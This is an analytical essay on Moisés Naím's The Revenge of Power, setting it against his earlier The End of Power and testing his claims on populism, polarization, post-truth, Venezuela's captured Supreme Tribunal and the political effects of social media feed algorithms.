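# Moisés Naím's The Revenge of Power: populism, polarization, post-truth and digital tools

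## From The End of Power to The Revenge of Power

*The Revenge of Power: How Autocrats Are Reinventing Politics for the 21st Century* is a book by the Venezuelan writer Moisés Naím about leaders, most of them elected, who dismantle democracy from within. St. Martin's Press published it in February 2022. Naím thinks Hugo Chávez, Viktor Orbán, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump, who have little else in common, all use populism, polarization and post-truth, and he calls them "3P autocrats". He also thinks they keep democratic institutions standing while freeing themselves from the limits of democracy, a form of rule he calls stealthocracy. The book is an odd sequel to *The End of Power* (2013), in which Naím argued that nearly everyone who held power was losing it.

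Naím was Venezuela's minister of trade and industry in 1989 and 1990, then an executive director of the World Bank, then editor of *Foreign Policy* magazine for 14 years. He is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. In *Moisés Naím on the New Dynamics of Political Power*, a March 2022 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, he recalled that as a minister he had far less power than people assumed. At the World Bank he regularly asked ministers and heads of state about their own power, and they all felt constrained too. A listener commenting below the transcript called this a platitude that C. P. Snow had already put into a 1964 novel about British politics. The listener has a point, because elected officials ought to feel constrained. Showing that the constraints have tightened requires comparing office-holders with their predecessors,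 which Naím set out to do in *The End of Power*.

### The thesis of 2013

Naím defines power as the capacity to make others do something or stop doing it. This is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, which Gedmin (2014) quotes at the start of *Power Failure?*, a review of *The End of Power*: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense doesn't depend on size. So when the interviewer in *Tracing the History and Decline of Political Power* (2013), a PBS NewsHour broadcast, objected that governments, armies and banks had never been bigger, Naím could agree and still argue that their power had declined. The Taliban were not beating the coalition army in Afghanistan, but they were denying it victory. He likened big governments to Gulliver tied down by the Lilliputians.

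Naím argued in *The End of Power* (*El fin del poder* in Spanish) that power had become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. The opening chapter uses chess as an example. Naím reports that the world had 88 grandmasters in 1972 and more than 1,200 when he was writing. They came from a much wider range of countries and backgrounds than before, newcomers beat established champions more often, and the average reign at the top had grown shorter.

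Naím's explanation starts from barriers. People in power sit behind something that keeps challengers out, such as money, sheer scale, habits of obedience or the lack of an alternative. Three "revolutions" have worn these barriers down, and in *Why Power Is Decaying in the Modern World* (2013) Naím gives each its own way of doing so. The "more" revolution overwhelms the barriers, the "mobility" revolution gets around them, and the "mentality" revolution, which grows out of the other two, undermines them. The magazine *Reason* printed an extract from Naím (2013), *The End of Power*, with examples of all three:

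- **More.** There are more people, countries, parties and companies, and people live longer and healthier lives, which makes them harder to regiment. Naím thinks it no coincidence that the Arab Spring began in Tunisia, whose economy had outperformed its North African neighbours' and had moved more poor people into the middle class than theirs had.
- **Mobility.** Power needs a captive audience. Engineers from Taiwan, India, Israel and China who had worked in Silicon Valley began to invest and start companies back home, and their way of doing business clashed with that of the local monopolies.
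- **Mentality.** People come to expect more. In India, where divorce was once shameful, divorced people in their eighties now advertise for new spouses.

Naím calls the winners micropowers: insurgents, fringe parties, start-ups, hackers, and "charismatic individuals" who seem to have come from nowhere.

He welcomed much of this but worried about paralysis, where nobody can make a decision because everyone can block it. In the extract he complains that many democracies are "overdosing on checks and balances". He told PBS that policies were choking in these checks, but immediately added that no government should have a blank check.

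### The revision of 2022

The first chapter of *The Revenge of Power* is about a worldwide attack on checks and balances. The courts, legislatures and rules that had seemed excessive in 2013 now need saving. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a country can have too many vetoes over its budget and too few over its president. But the emphasis has reversed, and Naím explains how in the book's *Introduction*, which Macmillan has put online.

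*The Revenge of Power* begins where *The End of Power* left off. Dispersal weakens the people who hold power and frustrates those who want it without limits. Both groups look for ways to gather power again, combining tools as old as politics with recent ones. Naím lists trends they exploit, from migration and middle-class insecurity to social media and "the advent of artificial intelligence". When one leader succeeds, others copy the method. Borrowing terms from mechanics, Naím says the centrifugal forces that disperse power have provoked centripetal forces that concentrate it. He calls the backlash inevitable but the outcome of the clash "far from predetermined".

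Naím's accounts of who is taking revenge vary. On the radio, in WNYC's *Populism, Polarization and Post-Truths*, he described established power-holders who saw newcomers coming and refused to stand by. The Spanish title, *La revancha de los poderosos* (2022), means "the revenge of the powerful" and suggests the same thing. In the book's introduction, though, most of the leading figures are newcomers, unconventional politicians who saw traditional power decay and recognized an opportunity. Chávez, who had been jailed for an attempted coup before he ran for president, was a micropower in the vocabulary of *The End of Power* (2013).

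The argument is stronger if the leaders in *The Revenge of Power* are newcomers, because *The End of Power* then explains their behavior. The earlier book argues that power has become easier to get, but harder to use and easier to lose. An outsider can therefore win office, but then has good reason to go after the judges and journalists who stand in the way.

The argument of *The Revenge of Power* follows from that of *The End of Power* only if scattered power can be collected again. Naím had described power as undergoing "decay", but Ainsley Elbra, who reviewed *The End of Power* for the London School of Economics in 2013, pointed out that in almost all of its examples somebody else picks up the power that an old institution loses. She thought "dispersing" or "diffusing" more accurate. If she was right, a later reconcentration is much less surprising.

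### Was the first book wrong?

The WNYC interview took place on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The host, Brian Lehrer, told listeners that he expected Naím to admit he had been wrong, but Naím declined. He said that power was dispersing and concentrating at the same time, and that *The End of Power* had already allowed for large pockets of concentrated power, from Goldman Sachs and Google to the Chinese Communist Party.

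Naím is right about the text. "By no means is big power dead," he wrote in 2013, and he added that the established players were fighting back and in many cases still prevailing. But he also thought their power was slowly shrinking. In his account, the presidents of the United States and China, the pope and the heads of the great banks still had immense power, but less than their predecessors. A president who has taken over the courts and cowed the press has *more* power than his predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Naím also wrote, in a line that Gedmin quotes, that dictators were finding "their power diminished and their numbers depleted".

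Naím's dates are also hard to reconcile. He told WNYC that the reaction had come in the nine years between the two books, but he told Democracy Paradox that the number of people living under autocracy had been growing for 15 years. That puts the start around 2007, well before *The End of Power* appeared. Vladimir Putin and Chávez, two of his main examples, were both in office by 2000. This timing supports the claim that the two processes run side by side, but it also means that the second was well under way while Naím was describing mainly the first.

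In his review of The End of Power, Gedmin warned that dictators might hold on to power by becoming shrewder. A former president of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, he remembered how health inspectors, tax collectors and fire marshals could make it difficult for a broadcaster to operate in Putin's Russia. He called Naím's projection "largely linear" and asked whether anything might soon reverse the "end of power". Naím answered that question eight years later in The Revenge of Power.

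A deeper problem with "both at once" is that no outcome could count against the theory. If power disperses in a country, the centrifugal forces have won, and if it concentrates, the centripetal forces have won. The theory can't predict anything without an account of when each side prevails. Such an account might point to the strength of the courts before the leader arrives, or to oil money that lets a government ignore its taxpayers. Naím asks in the introduction why power is concentrating in some places and fragmenting in others. But Didi Kuo, in *How the world has been 'made safe for autocracy'*, a review for *The Washington Post*, found him more interested in describing the many conditions that favour autocrats than in tracing a single cause. A single cause is perhaps too much to ask, but the book would be stronger if it ranked the conditions, or if it explained a case where most of them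 were present and the autocrat still failed.

When the war in Ukraine was a day old, Lehrer asked Naím how the book explained the invasion. Naím replied that in five years Putin might look like an example of power that had become fleeting, or of power concentrated through the three Ps. It was sensible not to guess so early, but his answer exposed the problem that either outcome would have fit his argument.

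Naím had been less cautious about Chávez. He told Democracy Paradox that he once wrote a column predicting that Chávez would not last, because his policies were so far from what was normal in Venezuela and from what the country needed. He advised letting Chávez serve his term, after which a successor would inherit a mess and the parties would go on alternating in power. In 2022, Naím called this a "big mistake". By then, Chávez and his chosen heir, Nicolás Maduro, had ruled for over two decades.

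Naím's other writing from those years also combines sharp diagnosis with hopeful forecasts. *Democracy Dictates Latin America's Future* (2002), published in the *Financial Times* shortly after a coup had briefly removed Chávez, argued that no group in Venezuela could hope to keep power by excluding the others. It also listed new obstacles for would-be dictators: internet activism, global television, and a charter that committed the states of the Americas to isolate any government that abandoned democracy. A year later, *Hugo Chavez and the Limits of Democracy* (2003), published in *The New York Times*, described Chávez's "often stealthy transgressions" and warned that elections are not enough without accountability. This was an early form of the idea of stealthocracy, which appeared 19 years later in *The Revenge of Power*.

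Naím understood quite soon what Chávez was doing, but he misjudged how long it could go on. He reasoned, as he later would in *The End of Power*, that a leader who governs badly and makes enemies everywhere will lose office because office is easy to lose. Chávez stayed in office by gaining control of the institutions that might have removed him. One bad forecast doesn't refute a theory, but Venezuela was the country Naím knew best, and he could not have known beforehand from the idea of decaying power that it would be an exception.

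### Corporate power

Naím's position on business also changed. *The End of Power* had extended its thesis to companies, and he summarized the evidence in a 2013 *Business Week* article, *Corporate Power Is Decaying. Get Used to It*. In 1980, a US company in the top fifth of its industry had a 10 percent risk of falling out of that group within five years. Two decades later, the risk was 25 percent. A Fortune 500 chief executive's chance of keeping the job for the next five years fell from 36 percent in 1992 to 25 percent in 1998. He concluded that the decay of power had curtailed monopolies and given consumers more choice and lower prices.

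These figures measure turnover, which is a poor guide to dominance. A company can replace its chief executives more often while increasing its control of a market. The leading company can also change often while each new leader takes a larger share than the last. One of Naím's favourite examples shows the problem. Kodak, long almost a monopolist in film, went bankrupt just as Instagram, an app with 13 employees, was sold for a billion dollars. Facebook bought it, so the small company that represented the new order became part of another giant.

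*The Revenge of Power* has a chapter titled "Corporate Power: Permanent or Ephemeral?" In 2013 Naím would have answered "ephemeral" without much hesitation. Publishers Weekly's review of the book doesn't give his current answer, but it does show how his view has shifted. According to the reviewer, Naím blames corporate consolidation, the anticompetitive practices of giant technology companies and deindustrialization for "status dissonance", the bitterness of people who hold a lower place in society than they expected, and for giving autocrats the tools to exploit it. Any of today's giants may still decline as Kodak did, but if its dominance lasts long enough to embitter voters, it will already have affected politics, whatever happens to the company afterwards.

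### The plan of the book

The book has two parts. The first, on the age of populism, polarization and post-truth, has four chapters, which cover the attack on checks and balances, the politics of fandom (political loyalty that works like attachment to a star or a sports team), the tools of power, and the hunt for people to blame. The second part describes a world made safe for autocracy and opens with the chapter on corporate power. Its later chapters cover the rejection of politics as such, which Naím calls a highway to populism, then power after truth, mafia states, the international reach of the 3P autocrats, and the pandemic.

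The first part roughly covers what the autocrats do and the second covers the conditions that help them, but post-truth is in the title of the first part and has its own chapter in the second. The eleventh and last chapter sets out five battles that democrats have to win, which Kuo lists as those against falsehoods, criminalized governments, foreign subversion, political cartels and illiberalism. A short epilogue is about finding a political home for people who have lost theirs.

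## How populism, polarization and post-truth weaken a democracy from within

Naím's autocrats exploit existing anger. *The Dictator's New Playbook* (Naím, 2022), an essay he adapted from the book for *Foreign Affairs*, traces much of this anger to status dissonance. Those who feel it mostly have food, a home and some income, but sense that they are slipping. This feeling may be all that a schoolteacher in the Philippines, a displaced autoworker in Michigan and an unemployed graduate in Moscow have in common. Status dissonance helps to explain how a country can grow richer and angrier at once. Naím's example is Chile, where a frustrated middle class erupted despite a stable democracy and a successful economy.

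Democracies depend on compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied, but Naím thinks many governments now fail to respond to problems, producing either gridlock or compromises so small that all sides despise them. He partly blames regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agencies that are supposed to regulate it. His examples are farming in the European Union, mining in Australia, telecommunications in Canada and cement in Japan. He argues that once a democracy's ability to solve problems falls below a "critical threshold", voters will listen to someone who promises simple solutions.

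Naím doesn't say how to tell where the threshold lies, and his own examples suggest that countries are often far from it. He describes regulatory capture in Australia, Canada and Japan, but none of them is on his list of countries with new autocrats, because someone still has to use the discontent to gain power.

### How each P leads to the next

Naím treats populism as a technique for seeking power that is compatible with almost any ideology. The populist reduces every dispute to a conflict between a noble people and a corrupt elite, then offers himself as the people's champion. Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico could both do this, though they agreed on very little. The populist can respond to any constraint on his power in the same way. If a court strikes down a decree, he can claim that the judges belong to the elite and that a law curbing their power protects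 the people.

Polarization follows almost automatically. People can compromise with a rival who wants lower taxes, but compromise with someone they see as a conspirator preying on the innocent looks like betrayal. *A New Form of Autocracy?* (2022), a Tocqueville 21 review that quotes the book at length, adds revenge as a motive. Naím regards "resentment" as a euphemism for revenge, the wish to hurt people who you think have wronged you.

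Because the leader speaks for the people, he also decides which opinions the real people hold. Voters in a healthy democracy can support a president on one issue and oppose him on another, but followers in a polarized one accept all his views, even when they contradict his earlier ones. Naím says Bolsonaro's supporters backed him when he claimed there was no corruption in his government, and also when he claimed the corruption wasn't his fault because he didn't know about it.

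Anyone who accepts both claims has stopped checking them against the facts. In post-truth politics, people now accept a statement as true because of who made it. Naím calls post-truth the "strategic use of confusion" and distinguishes it from ordinary lying. It aims to confuse people until they can no longer tell truth from falsehood, and the internet has made this much easier.

Some of Naím's examples fit this definition badly. He says that Evo Morales got millions of Bolivians to believe that term limits violated human rights, and that Trump persuaded countless supporters that storming the Capitol was a stand for honest elections. These people held definite beliefs and weren't confused. The account works better if post-truth has two audiences: followers, who believe the leader, and everyone else, who hears so many conflicting stories that they stop trying to find out what happened.

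Naím's test for who counts as a 3P autocrat is also a problem. On Democracy Paradox, he accused George W. Bush of a big lie about Iraq's weapons but said Bush wasn't a 3P autocrat. He explained that the test is whether a leader stealthily undermines checks and balances. That's a sensible test, but it makes the claim that 3P autocrats attack checks and balances true by definition. To show that the three Ps do the damage, Naím would have to start with all the leaders who used them and see how many went on to attack the courts.

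### P+P+P=C

Naím had already combined the three Ps in *P+P+P=C* (2020), a column first published in the Spanish newspaper *El País*. The C stands for continuism, from the Spanish *continuismo*, in which leaders bend institutions, laws and even the constitution to stay in power. He thought this was the most dangerous part, because a country can recover from a single term of a bad populist government. Venezuela might have survived one term of Chávez, but two decades of the same regime devastated it.

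Populism, polarization and post-truth each help a leader stay in power. Populism gets him into office and gives him a reason to remain there. Polarization gives him followers who want to beat the other side so badly that they accept his need to cling to power. In Naím's view, societies outlasted such leaders before by holding on to the truth, and post-truth disables that defence.

Naím links the three Ps with plus signs, but he writes that populism's destructive power "multiplies" when polarization and post-truth join it. If so, a country that gets rid of any one of them greatly reduces its problem, whereas most of the problem would remain if their effects only added up.

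Naím applies the idea of continuism too broadly. He lists the Brazil of Lula and Dilma Rousseff alongside Putin's Russia and Daniel Ortega's Nicaragua. But Lula left office in 2011 at the end of his second term, Rousseff had won an election to succeed him, and Congress later removed her. If continuism includes a party winning several elections in a row, it also includes much of ordinary democratic politics.

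### Chávez and his fans

Naím uses the idea of a "politics of fandom" to explain why followers stay loyal when a leader fails them. They identify with the leader as sports fans do with a team, so they don't switch parties when they are disappointed, and they take criticism of the leader as criticism of themselves.

For most of his presidency, Chávez had a weekly television show, *Aló Presidente*, on which he told stories, sang songs from his childhood, phoned Fidel Castro and raged at his enemies. In each episode he also talked to a few supporters one at a time, learned their names and drew out the details of their troubles. He would complain about the price of chicken, then tearfully hug a woman who couldn't afford her children's school supplies. Naím compares him to Oprah and thinks these conversations were the most important part of the show, doing more than the political tirades to turn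 followers into fans. In Naím's account, Chávez then converted their adulation into power and used it to dismantle the constitution's checks and balances.

Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) describes how Hugo Chávez took control of the courts. In August 1999, the first year of his presidency, the assembly writing a new constitution set up an emergency commission to investigate the Supreme Court and about 1,200 other judges. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, considered this unconstitutional but couldn't persuade a majority of her colleagues. She resigned, saying the court had "killed itself to avoid being murdered". Legislators chose the judges of a new Supreme Tribunal through a committee of 15 lawmakers, although the new constitution required a committee drawn from civil society.

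Even this tribunal defied Chávez after the failed coup of April 2002, voting 11 to 9 to drop proceedings against four senior officers he wanted to punish. In 2004 the legislature passed a law to force judges out and bring others in, and that December it enlarged the tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and appointed 17 new ones.

Fandom matters here if it won Chávez the majorities he needed or kept his supporters loyal later. The dates favour the second possibility, because the takeover began in 1999, when his weekly show had had little time to build a loyal following. The old judiciary also had few defenders, since corruption scandals and backlogs had already discredited it (Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk, 2025). Naím's evidence for the show's effect on viewers is his own observation. That is some evidence, but surveys comparing viewers with non-viewers would be stronger, particularly since many Venezuelans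 had an ordinary reason to support Chávez, whose government spent oil money on them.

### Stealthocracy

When generals seize power, they announce it on television. Naím told Democracy Paradox that a coup is an event, whereas the new autocrats work through a process of many changes, some almost invisible, inside the administration, the legislature and the supreme court. One day people discover that the president controls everything that should constrain him. In the book, Naím compares this to the story, which he admits is "zoologically suspect", of the frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter.

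The result is stealthocracy, and Naím describes the counterfeits of three institutions that it relies on:

- **Pseudo-elections.** Ortega did not abolish Nicaragua's 2021 election. He jailed all his main opponents in the months before it.
- **Pseudo-law.** Naím means laws that look general but apply to one case, usually to free the leader from some limit. In 2001 Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's prime minister and the owner of a media empire, helped change the rules on conflicts of interest so that they exempted his own media ventures. In a line that Democracy Digest quotes from the book, Naím likens this to pseudoscience, which copies the outward forms of science.
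- **A pseudo-press.** Orbán's allies bought hundreds of private Hungarian news outlets and consolidated them. The content changed gradually, until readers could hardly distinguish the reporting from government propaganda.

Some of these cases were much stealthier than others. Naím thinks that few people outside a small, politically savvy circle noticed what was happening to the Hungarian press. But nobody could miss the arrest of every serious candidate in Nicaragua, and Sosa herself announced the death of Venezuela's Supreme Court. In a sentence from the book that the podcast's host read back to him, Naím also writes that 3P autocrats became popular "because of their authoritarianism, not despite it." A leader whose supporters want a strongman has no need to hide from them, so the disguise must be mainly for other people, such as undecided voters and foreign governments.

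According to Naím, these rulers still hold elections because they need legitimacy. A government can get it from its origin, by winning a vote, or from its performance, by governing well. Since governing well has become so difficult, they depend on the vote.

Rulers who rig elections have to choose between eliminating the risk of losing and gaining legitimacy, because an election confers little legitimacy unless people believe that the ruler could have lost. Ortega eliminated the risk, and lost most of the legitimacy as a result. Orbán's party drew districts that under-represented hostile areas. Naím also counts elections held this way as pseudo-elections, but the opposition could still win, and in 2026 it did. Orbán conceded, which not everybody had expected, as the political scientist Yascha Mounk remarked.

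After Venezuela's electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of the disputed July 2024 election, he sought legitimacy by asking the Supreme Tribunal to review and certify the result. Caracas Chronicles interpreted this as an attempt to calm Brazil and Mexico. The judge in charge had previously held public office for Maduro's party.

### The 45,474 rulings

Naím writes that in 2015 a group of Venezuelan legal scholars published an analysis of 45,474 of this tribunal's rulings from 2005 to 2013, and that the court had sided with the executive in every case. The number of rulings is correct, but the scholars did not find that the court always sided with the executive.

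The study is a 2014 book by Antonio Canova, Luis Herrera, Rosa Rodríguez and Giuseppe Graterol, whose title means "The Supreme Tribunal at the Service of the Revolution". In an earlier, smaller count, Canova found that the government had lost one of 325 cases in one chamber in 2007, according to *Supreme Court Assessment Underscores Reflexive Partisanship* (2009), a cable from the US Embassy in Caracas. The winner, a woman injured by a municipal bus in 1992, received about $1,000.

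For the larger study, the researchers counted every decision in the three chambers that hear challenges to public authorities, sorted the decisions by type and outcome, and examined the reasoning in politically important cases. Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), which the association behind the study sent to the UN Human Rights Committee, gives the results:

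| Chamber | All decisions | Cases that tested public authorities | Claims that succeeded at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | 20,798 | About 9 percent of decisions | 7 percent of those |
| Political-Administrative | 22,813 | 1,197 judgments on annulling official acts and 363 on damages | 118 and 89 |
| Electoral | 1,863 | 50 judgments on public elections | 12 |

The three totals add up to 45,474, but most of these decisions couldn't have gone for or against the executive. Many were procedural, and others settled disputes inside trade unions, universities and sports clubs. Public bodies sometimes lost when they were defendants. The Constitutional Chamber even upheld challenges to two presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the state attorney's office.

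The researchers found that no constitutional complaint against the president succeeded. The Political-Administrative Chamber never questioned an expropriation or a price control, and never awarded more than $200,000 against a public body. Of the nine successful election cases where the researchers could tell which side benefited, eight favored the government's side.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) summarized the study as showing that the tribunal had never ruled against the government, but mentioned the two exceptions further down. Caracas Chronicles (2015) then wrote that the government had "lost not a single case out of 45,474". Naím's version is very close to the 2015 wording.

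Even the correct figures can't show that Chávez changed the court, because the count begins after he had packed it. The tribunal rejected 90 percent of the suits to annul official acts, but governments in many countries win most of the cases against them, so this figure means little without the rate in 1995, or in Colombia, for comparison. The mix of cases may also have changed, since people who expect to lose stop suing. Canova thought that publicizing his earlier findings might discourage people from suing.

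In a more telling comparison from the study, the Political-Administrative Chamber granted 17 of the 966 urgent interim orders that private parties requested against public bodies, but 99 of the 100 that public bodies requested against private parties. The government's lawyers may have had stronger cases, but it's hard to believe that this explains the whole gap.

A comparison over time is needed because packing a court doesn't necessarily weaken liberal democracy, as Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri (2023) point out in *Court-packing and democratic decay*. Raúl Sánchez Urribarri (2011) made this comparison in *Courts between Democracy and Hybrid Authoritarianism*. He found that the Constitutional Chamber was briefly influential early in Chávez's rule, and that the intervention of 2004 reduced its role.

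Garoupa and colleagues date the decline of Venezuela's judicial independence earlier, to Chávez's constitutional overhaul in 1999. They estimated what would have happened without the overhaul by using a weighted average of Ibero-American countries whose courts had followed a similar path before 1999. Judicial independence fell rapidly after 1999 and never recovered, and the changes of 2004 only entrenched the damage. Their data come from expert ratings, so the experts' general opinion of Chávez may have influenced the scores.

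Caracas Chronicles attributes the court's 11–9 vote against Chávez in 2002 to a split in the government, in which many of the judges were loyal to Luis Miquelena, Chávez's former right-hand man, who had just turned against him. The vote may not support the later date, then, because judges can defy a president without being independent. Whichever date is right, Chávez captured the court, and these two studies are better evidence of that than the number Naím chose.

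### The criminalized state

A government that has nothing to fear from the courts can also break the law. On Democracy Paradox, Naím described three ways governments do this. In ordinary corruption, an official colludes with someone outside the government, for example to skim 20 percent off the cost of a highway. In a kleptocracy, the ruler and his family and friends loot the whole country, but only to get rich. A criminalized state also uses crime to govern, for instance to silence critics at home or pursue its foreign policy.

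Naím's clearest example is Venezuelan gold. He writes that Colombian guerrillas mine it illegally in Venezuela's jungles, in league with Maduro's government, and that others launder it in Qatar and Turkey to get around US sanctions. The scheme makes the thieves rich and also keeps the government in power. Naím's American example is much weaker. He says that the Trump Organization's ties to Russian oligarchs and officials led to Trump's first impeachment, but that impeachment was about pressure on Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden.

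Naím isn't consistent about how crime relates to the rest of the autocrats' method. In the book's introduction, their ultimate goal is power for life, but in the essay it is to turn the state into a "profit center" for a criminal circle, which uses the proceeds to tighten its grip on power. The two goals can reinforce each other. Money buys support, and a ruler who has committed crimes may go to prison if he leaves office, which gives him a reason to stay that has nothing to do with populism.

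I would treat the criminalized state as a separate claim.

In the interview, Naím's examples of criminalized states are Russia, Venezuela and some cases in the Balkans. His list of 3P autocrats is much longer and includes Narendra Modi in India and Sebastian Kurz in Austria. A military junta could also traffic drugs as a tool of policy without any populism. The three Ps help a ruler remove the judges and journalists who would expose a criminalized state, but whether the ruler builds one probably depends more on what there is to steal and which smugglers are already operating.

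## Social media, algorithms, disinformation and surveillance in the book's argument

Chávez took over Venezuela's courts without much help from the internet. When his legislators packed the Supreme Tribunal in 2004, Facebook was a website for American college students, and his weekly show aired on ordinary television. Naím (2022) writes in *Tyrants are gutting democracy with populism, polarisation and post-truth*, an article for *The New European*, that Berlusconi, who started even earlier, created a post-truth public sphere "before the internet had even gone mainstream".

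Populism, polarization and post-truth can work without digital technology, but Naím claims that new technologies multiply their power. Social media give a leader direct access to his followers, and ranking algorithms decide which posts spread. Bots and fake accounts spread disinformation. Surveillance lets a government identify its opponents. In his essays and interviews about the book, Naím is definite about direct access and disinformation but says much less about algorithms and surveillance.

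### Direct access, and the millions who help

A leader who can speak directly to his followers doesn't need a party or a newspaper to carry his message. In Kuo's summary of the book, a celebrity fan base and private control of the media give leaders this access and magnify the appeal of populism. Naím is firm about this, but his best examples come from television. Tocqueville 21 quotes a passage crediting Trump with a gift for getting himself "noticed, written about, talked about, covered", but even in his case journalists did most of the writing and covering.

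Social media also have a weakness that state television lacks, because somebody else owns them. Twitter banned Trump in January 2021. A reviewer for the *New York Journal of Books* noted that Trump's replacement, Truth Social, took in less than $4 million in its first year, and doubted that his "cranky posts" there would help him become a real autocrat. But revenue is a poor measure of political reach, and Trump won the presidency again in 2024. Twitter had restored his account by then, but the ban had evidently not driven away his supporters.

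The host of Democracy Paradox objected to Naím that Hitler and Mussolini used the same tools. Naím agreed that post-truth used to be called propaganda and that Hitler had a ministry for it. But he said governments no longer run propaganda alone, because "millions of individuals" now take part, some of them constructively.

Naím didn't explain why ordinary people's participation in spreading disinformation matters so much, but the politics of fandom may explain it. Fans forward false stories unpaid, recipients hear them from a cousin rather than a ministry, and the government can deny involvement. Ordinary people also passed on propaganda in the 1930s, so the change must be in how fast they can do it and how many people each can reach.

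Mass participation can also hurt an autocrat. A propaganda minister decides what his ministry sends out but can't decide what millions of people post, and some of them will post about problems such as the price of chicken. Naím concedes that people did use the internet to organize against dictators, as its enthusiasts had promised. In 2002 he was hopeful too, and counted internet activism among the obstacles facing would-be dictators. If participation now favors autocrats, something other than participation itself must explain why.

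### What feed algorithms do

One possible cause is algorithmic amplification, the wider reach that a platform's ranking system gives to some posts. Naím doesn't discuss it in his *Foreign Affairs* essay. He instead blames the explosion of online media and the loss of trust in traditional gatekeepers, which has made bald-faced lying much less damaging to a politician's reputation. Both would be problems even if every feed showed the newest posts first.

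Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, had already made a fuller argument about ranking in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Deibert 2019). He argues that platforms sell attention to advertisers, so they design algorithms to hold it, and these favor extreme or divisive material over calm discussion. People who can't keep up with the volume of information rely on what they already believe. Fact-checkers fall behind, and citizens eventually grow too tired and cynical to hold anyone to account.

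Amplification doesn't require an autocrat to do anything. Unless he controls the platform, it is a condition he benefits from, much like a bad economy, so calling it his tool is misleading.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes didn't detectably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off comes too late, because people will still see any accounts it has already led them to follow in a chronological feed.

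They therefore tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept the same feed.

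| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome, but switching it off had no significant effects. A small sample can't explain this difference, because the group that switched it off was three times as large. The two groups may differ, since people who had chosen the chronological feed were an unusual minority. But Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off. The null result on Meta's platforms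 therefore doesn't show that algorithms have no political effect.

Some of these findings support Naím's argument. X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional media, which fits his point about gatekeepers. The result on the Trump investigations is also close to what a 3P autocrat needs, because prosecutors are one of the checks on a leader. But although the algorithm moved opinions to the right, it had no significant effect in either direction on partisanship or affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the other party, and these estimates were precise. Polarization is the P that people usually blame on algorithms.

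Particular posts can have that effect, though. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange American users' X feeds before the 2024 election. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the researchers spent a week pushing hostile posts far down some users' feeds and adding more hostile posts to other users' feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

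After the one-week experiment, users who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a thermometer from 0 to 100, than users whose feeds stayed the same. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the margins of error range from almost nothing to more than four degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it could not measure whether the change lasted. Users also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feeds, but this had faded by the final survey.

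The two experiments on X are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how many hostile posts users saw, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, which may not have differed enough in hostility to have an effect. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with Deibert's account, because an algorithm that optimizes for engagement would then promote political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular. It would still spread a lot of hostility, because a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile.

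There is therefore some evidence, at least in the United States, that feeds affect users' feelings and opinions. The later steps in Naím's argument don't have this kind of support. Neither experiment on X measured whether users would let a leader pack a court, or whether they became less able to tell truth from falsehood.

### Disinformation at home and abroad

Naím is much firmer about disinformation. In *The New European*, he describes two ways of producing it. One is the "fire hose of falsehood", which the Kremlin pioneered, a barrage of obvious lies told seriously until viewers can't cope. The other uses many bots, automated accounts that make a false or divisive claim look popular or attack an opponent's reputation. Only the bots need social media, and Naím told WNYC that post-truth includes social media but isn't limited to it.

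A ruler who can't count on millions of volunteers to participate can use bots to fake them. Deibert cites an estimate that between 9 and 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots, and reports that Facebook deleted 1.3 billion fake accounts in six months. However, these figures cover fake accounts of every kind, and bots have no influence if nobody reads their posts.

The ninth chapter is about 3P autocrats going global. According to Kuo, Naím describes the young Putin training at the KGB while the Soviets developed disinformation against Senator Henry "Scoop" Jackson, who they feared would run for president. The internet has since made such operations cheap. Naím sees Russian interference in the 2016 US election as one in a long line of online interventions. He is more cautious about Spain. Tocqueville 21 reports that he writes that the Russian and Venezuelan governments have been accused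 of meddling in the 2017 elections and in Catalonia's independence referendum. (Spain held no general election that year, but Catalonia held a regional one in December.) He calls such meddling "sharp power" and thinks it may be the "most unprecedented and insidious" form of disruption in the book.

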